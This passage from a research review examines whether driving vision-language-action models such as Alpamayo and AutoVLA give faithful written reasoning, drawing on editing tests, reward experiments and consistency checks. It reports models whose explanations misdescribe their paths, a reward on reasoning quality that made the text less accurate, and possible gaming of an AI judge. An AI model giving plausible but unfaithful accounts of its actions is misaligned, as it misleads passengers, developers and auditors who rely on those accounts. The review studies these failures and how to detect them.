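The researchers also erased the object that a model had cited from the camera images, then had the model write a new text and produce a new path. They prepared images for 157 objects cited by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 cited by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 cited by AutoVLA. None of the new texts treated the removed object as still present. This counts in the models' favour, because a model that had only learned to mention a pedestrian at every crossing would still have mentioned one after the pedestrian was erased.

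The result shows that the images affect the text, but it does not establish whether the text affects the path. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. In the edited version, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed almost the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but do not report how many they found. Even if the path had changed to match the text, this would not have shown that the text caused the change, because the action generator could have responded directly to the edited images.

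### Stated direction and road curvature

Unedited text can also misdescribe the path. The researchers selected unedited scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right, and checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
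| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

ORION stated a direction too rarely to support a conclusion. The Alpamayo models did about as well as guessing, but road curvature could have distorted their results. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) told their data-labelling model that a curving road carries a car's path sideways even when the car stays in its lane. Over a distance s on a bend of radius R, the sideways shift is roughly s² / 2R. A car at 12 m/s covers 77 m in 6.4 seconds, so on a very gentle bend of radius 1 km its endpoint shifts by about 3 m. If the road curves left, a car that moves half a metre to the right relative to the road would therefore be counted as moving left.

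*Alpamayo-R1* also defines nudges as brief shifts to get past an obstacle, so the car may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for either problem. AutoVLA's endpoints were typically 7 m apart. This suggests that many of its movements were turns, which a gentle bend would not hide.

The 46% may therefore mean that Alpamayo-1.5's text predicts its path poorly, or that the endpoint is a poor measure of a nudge. Measuring the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane would help to show which. The road's curvature can't explain the results of editing the text, because the original and edited paths follow the same road.

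AutoVLA's text and path showed high agreement, but the text may not have guided the path, which changed little when the researchers changed the text's meaning. Both could have followed the driving instruction, for example to turn left at the junction, which would make them agree even if the text had no effect on the path.

### The hypothesis that reasoning and planning are decoupled

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, propose that under current training, reasoning is a by-product of planning rather than a cause of it. They trained versions of the same model on about 50,000 driving samples, leaving out different kinds of information. The table shows scores for three-second plans. The open-loop score compares the plan with recorded driving. For the closed-loop score, the model drives in a simulator while other road users repeat their recorded movements.

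| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, own motion and route | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, own motion and route | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Own motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The version with no images did as well as the full version. It had learned to extend its recent motion along the route, a shortcut typical of causal confusion. Because a model can score 92 on this test without seeing the road, the score is weak evidence of what the images contribute, let alone the reasoning.

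The researchers also replaced the decision in the fully trained model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A version of the paper includes this direct edit, although Manalu and colleagues describe the study as lacking one.

In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a move from the left looked like a move from the right. In every output they inspected, the text still described the correct manoeuvre based on the images, but the planned path went the opposite way. The text would therefore have misled a passenger about which way the car planned to turn.

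This is strong evidence of decoupling in the models trained in that study, which received their own speed and past positions as text. But the hypothesis does not hold for every VLA, because changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning did change its path. *CausalDriveBench* reports a seemingly conflicting result from a single scene, where replacing the model's reasoning with contradictory rationales left its path unchanged. This shows that the model can ignore its reasoning, but not how often it does.

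Across 13 models tested on the same benchmark, there was almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well a model answered questions about causes and how accurately it predicted the recorded path. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A model could also answer such questions well without those answers affecting how it drives.

### What reasoning contributes during training

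Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance but need not be faithful. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the error on difficult scenes was 0.99 m after training on paths alone and 0.87 m after training on both paths and written reasoning. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11% of the time instead of 17%. The reasoning was useful, but the benefit could have come from the model using the text while driving or from being trained to write it.

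In research on robot arms, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, found that learning to write reasoning gave a robot a better internal representation of its task. Robots trained this way did better than robots trained without reasoning, even when they skipped the writing while acting. Reading the reasoning while acting also helped.

Developers have a good reason to skip generating written reasoning, which takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds Alpamayo-R1 needs for each decision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that a faster model may keep the performance gains of training on reasoning but not the faithfulness of that reasoning.

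The model that writes the reasoning may also not be the one that drives. NVIDIA says its Alpamayo models' reasoning makes decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation", but it also describes the models as cloud-side teachers, which developers use to train smaller models that run in cars. The teacher's explanation would not explain the smaller model's decision, even if it faithfully described the teacher's own. The four models whose text Manalu and colleagues edited did not include the newest, Alpamayo 2 Super.

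Better driving doesn't imply better reasoning either. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning (training with rewards) on 200 scenes. After the training, the model often predicted better paths even when its written reasoning was unchanged or worse.

### A definition and five checks

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness through interventions. Their model writes in three stages: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision (z₃). If someone replaces stage z_k with z′_k, a faithful model must satisfy

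p(a | do(z_k = z′_k), o, earlier stages) = average of p(a | z₃)

Here o is the observation, do(…) marks the intervention, and the average is taken over the decisions the model might write after the change. The observation can therefore affect the action only through the text. If someone changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the model must produce a right turn, even though the images originally led it to stay in its lane.

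This is probably too strict for a good driving model. "Turn right" doesn't describe the shape of the junction, so the model needs the images to steer through it safely. For most explanations, it would be enough for the text to determine which manoeuvre the model chooses and the images to guide how the model carries it out.

Because interventions are difficult to build into training, the researchers use five checks of consistency instead:

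1. Does the scene description match the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the decision follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the decision?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

The fifth check catches a path that fits the decision but not its justification. For example, if the decision is only "yield" but the justification calls for slowing down sharply, a path that barely slows might pass the fourth check and fail the fifth.

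A model can pass all five checks and still give unfaithful reasoning. Suppose it brakes only because the car's recent motion shows that the car is already slowing. Its output could still include an accurate description of a cyclist, a statement that the car should let her pass, a decision to yield and a path that slows down. These steps would all be consistent with each other, but removing the cyclist from the images or the text would not change the braking.

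The proof that a faithful model must pass the checks assumes that each stage follows from the one before. The first check can also fail a faithful explanation, because a model that writes "cyclist" for a plastic bag may brake because it wrote that word. Failing this check may therefore indicate bad perception rather than an unfaithful explanation.

### Training text and action to agree

Developers can reward a model when its text and action match. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a program converts the predicted path into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and uses fixed rules to compare the two. The reward is 1 if they agree on both speed and direction, and 0 otherwise. The table shows results for a small version with half a billion parameters.

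| Training | Quality of the reasoning (0 to 5) | Agreement of text and action | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for reasoning quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Rewards for quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

When training rewarded only the quality of the written reasoning, the text became a worse description of what the car did. Another language model scored quality by comparing the text with a reference answer, so plausible reasoning was rewarded whether or not the car's path matched it. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the path corrected this, although the researchers measured the improvement with the same kind of rule they had used in training.

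Written reasoning is easier to compare with the model's actions when it is in fixed fields rather than free text. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) uses rules to reward agreement between such fields and the chosen manoeuvre.

Foutter and colleagues turned their five checks into a reward. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label reasoning traces, then trained a smaller model called Pinocchio to predict the labels. Pinocchio's predictions were correct about 87% of the time, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally. They trained driving models on American data with several rewards, tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, and used Gemini to judge the results.

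| Reward | Passed all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Similarity to reference reasoning and behaviour | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Path accuracy, and a path that fits its own text better than a swapped one | 43.9% | 4.20 m |
| Path accuracy and the five checks | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The five checks raised consistency considerably but slightly reduced accuracy. Almost two in five outputs still failed at least one check, most often because the scene description did not match the image or the path did not fit the justification. Gemini had also labelled Pinocchio's training data, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini accepts.

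The reward in the fourth row came closest to the interventional definition, because it favoured paths that were more likely given the model's own text than given text for a different manoeuvre. Yet it hardly raised the consistency score above the score from rewarding path accuracy alone. Either the reward failed to make the path depend on the text, or the score does not detect such dependence. Editing the trained models' texts would help to distinguish these possibilities.

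The researchers then used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 German scenes. They counted how often a model's text and path were each appropriate to the hazard, and how often the two were consistent with each other and with the hazard.

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Consistent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the five checks | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
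| Trained on path accuracy only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper describes the 7.6% as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5, but the difference is five scenes versus three and could easily be chance. The low scores are more informative. The best model changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes, but in at least 16 of them its text and path did not form a fully consistent response. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so they may do better with real hazards. But an investigator would most want to rely on the text when the hazard is unusual.

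### Checking agreement while the robot runs

A robot can also compare its text with its action before it moves. Foutter and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues that discards action sequences inconsistent with the robot's written plan. With such a filter, a different plan can lead to a different action, so the text influences what the robot does, though only slightly if the candidate actions are nearly the same.

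A car could apply a simple rule, like the one used to train Alpamayo-R1, to check that its planned manoeuvre matches the one in its written reasoning. This would catch a case that Foutter and colleagues describe, in which a model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up. But if a car writes "slow down because of the cyclist" and slows down for some other reason, the manoeuvres match and the rule would miss the error.

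When the text and the path disagree, following the text is not always safer. In the mirrored-motion test the text was right and the path was wrong, but a text can also describe an obstacle that isn't there. It is better to treat a mismatch as a fault and have the car slow down or switch to an independent planner. Developers should also record mismatches so they can investigate the kinds of scene where they are frequent.

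### What each audience can infer

A passenger can treat a reasoning trace as the model's description of the scene, which will sometimes be wrong, but not yet as the reason for what the car does. Any announcement of a manoeuvre, whether to a passenger or to a driver about to take over, should be based on the planned path, because the trace may give the wrong direction.

Developers can use the trace to form useful hypotheses about what caused an action. If it mentions a cyclist, removing the cyclist from the images is a good first test. The developer can then edit the text, with a paraphrase as a control, to test whether the sentence itself had any effect. The result applies only to the model tested, as the differences between AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models show.

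An investigator should keep the trace with the other records. A trace that mentions the cyclist is some evidence that information about her reached the language model, since the texts in the removal tests stopped mentioning removed objects. It does not show that the action generator used the information. A trace that omits her is weaker evidence that the model did not detect her, because a single sentence may leave out something the model detected.

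An auditor or regulator should not accept fluent reasoning traces as evidence of how a car makes decisions. If a manufacturer relies on traces in its safety case, it should supply results from tests that edit the reasoning text and remove objects from the scene, run on the exact software used in the car. An insurer learns nothing from the trace beyond what is in the record of control.
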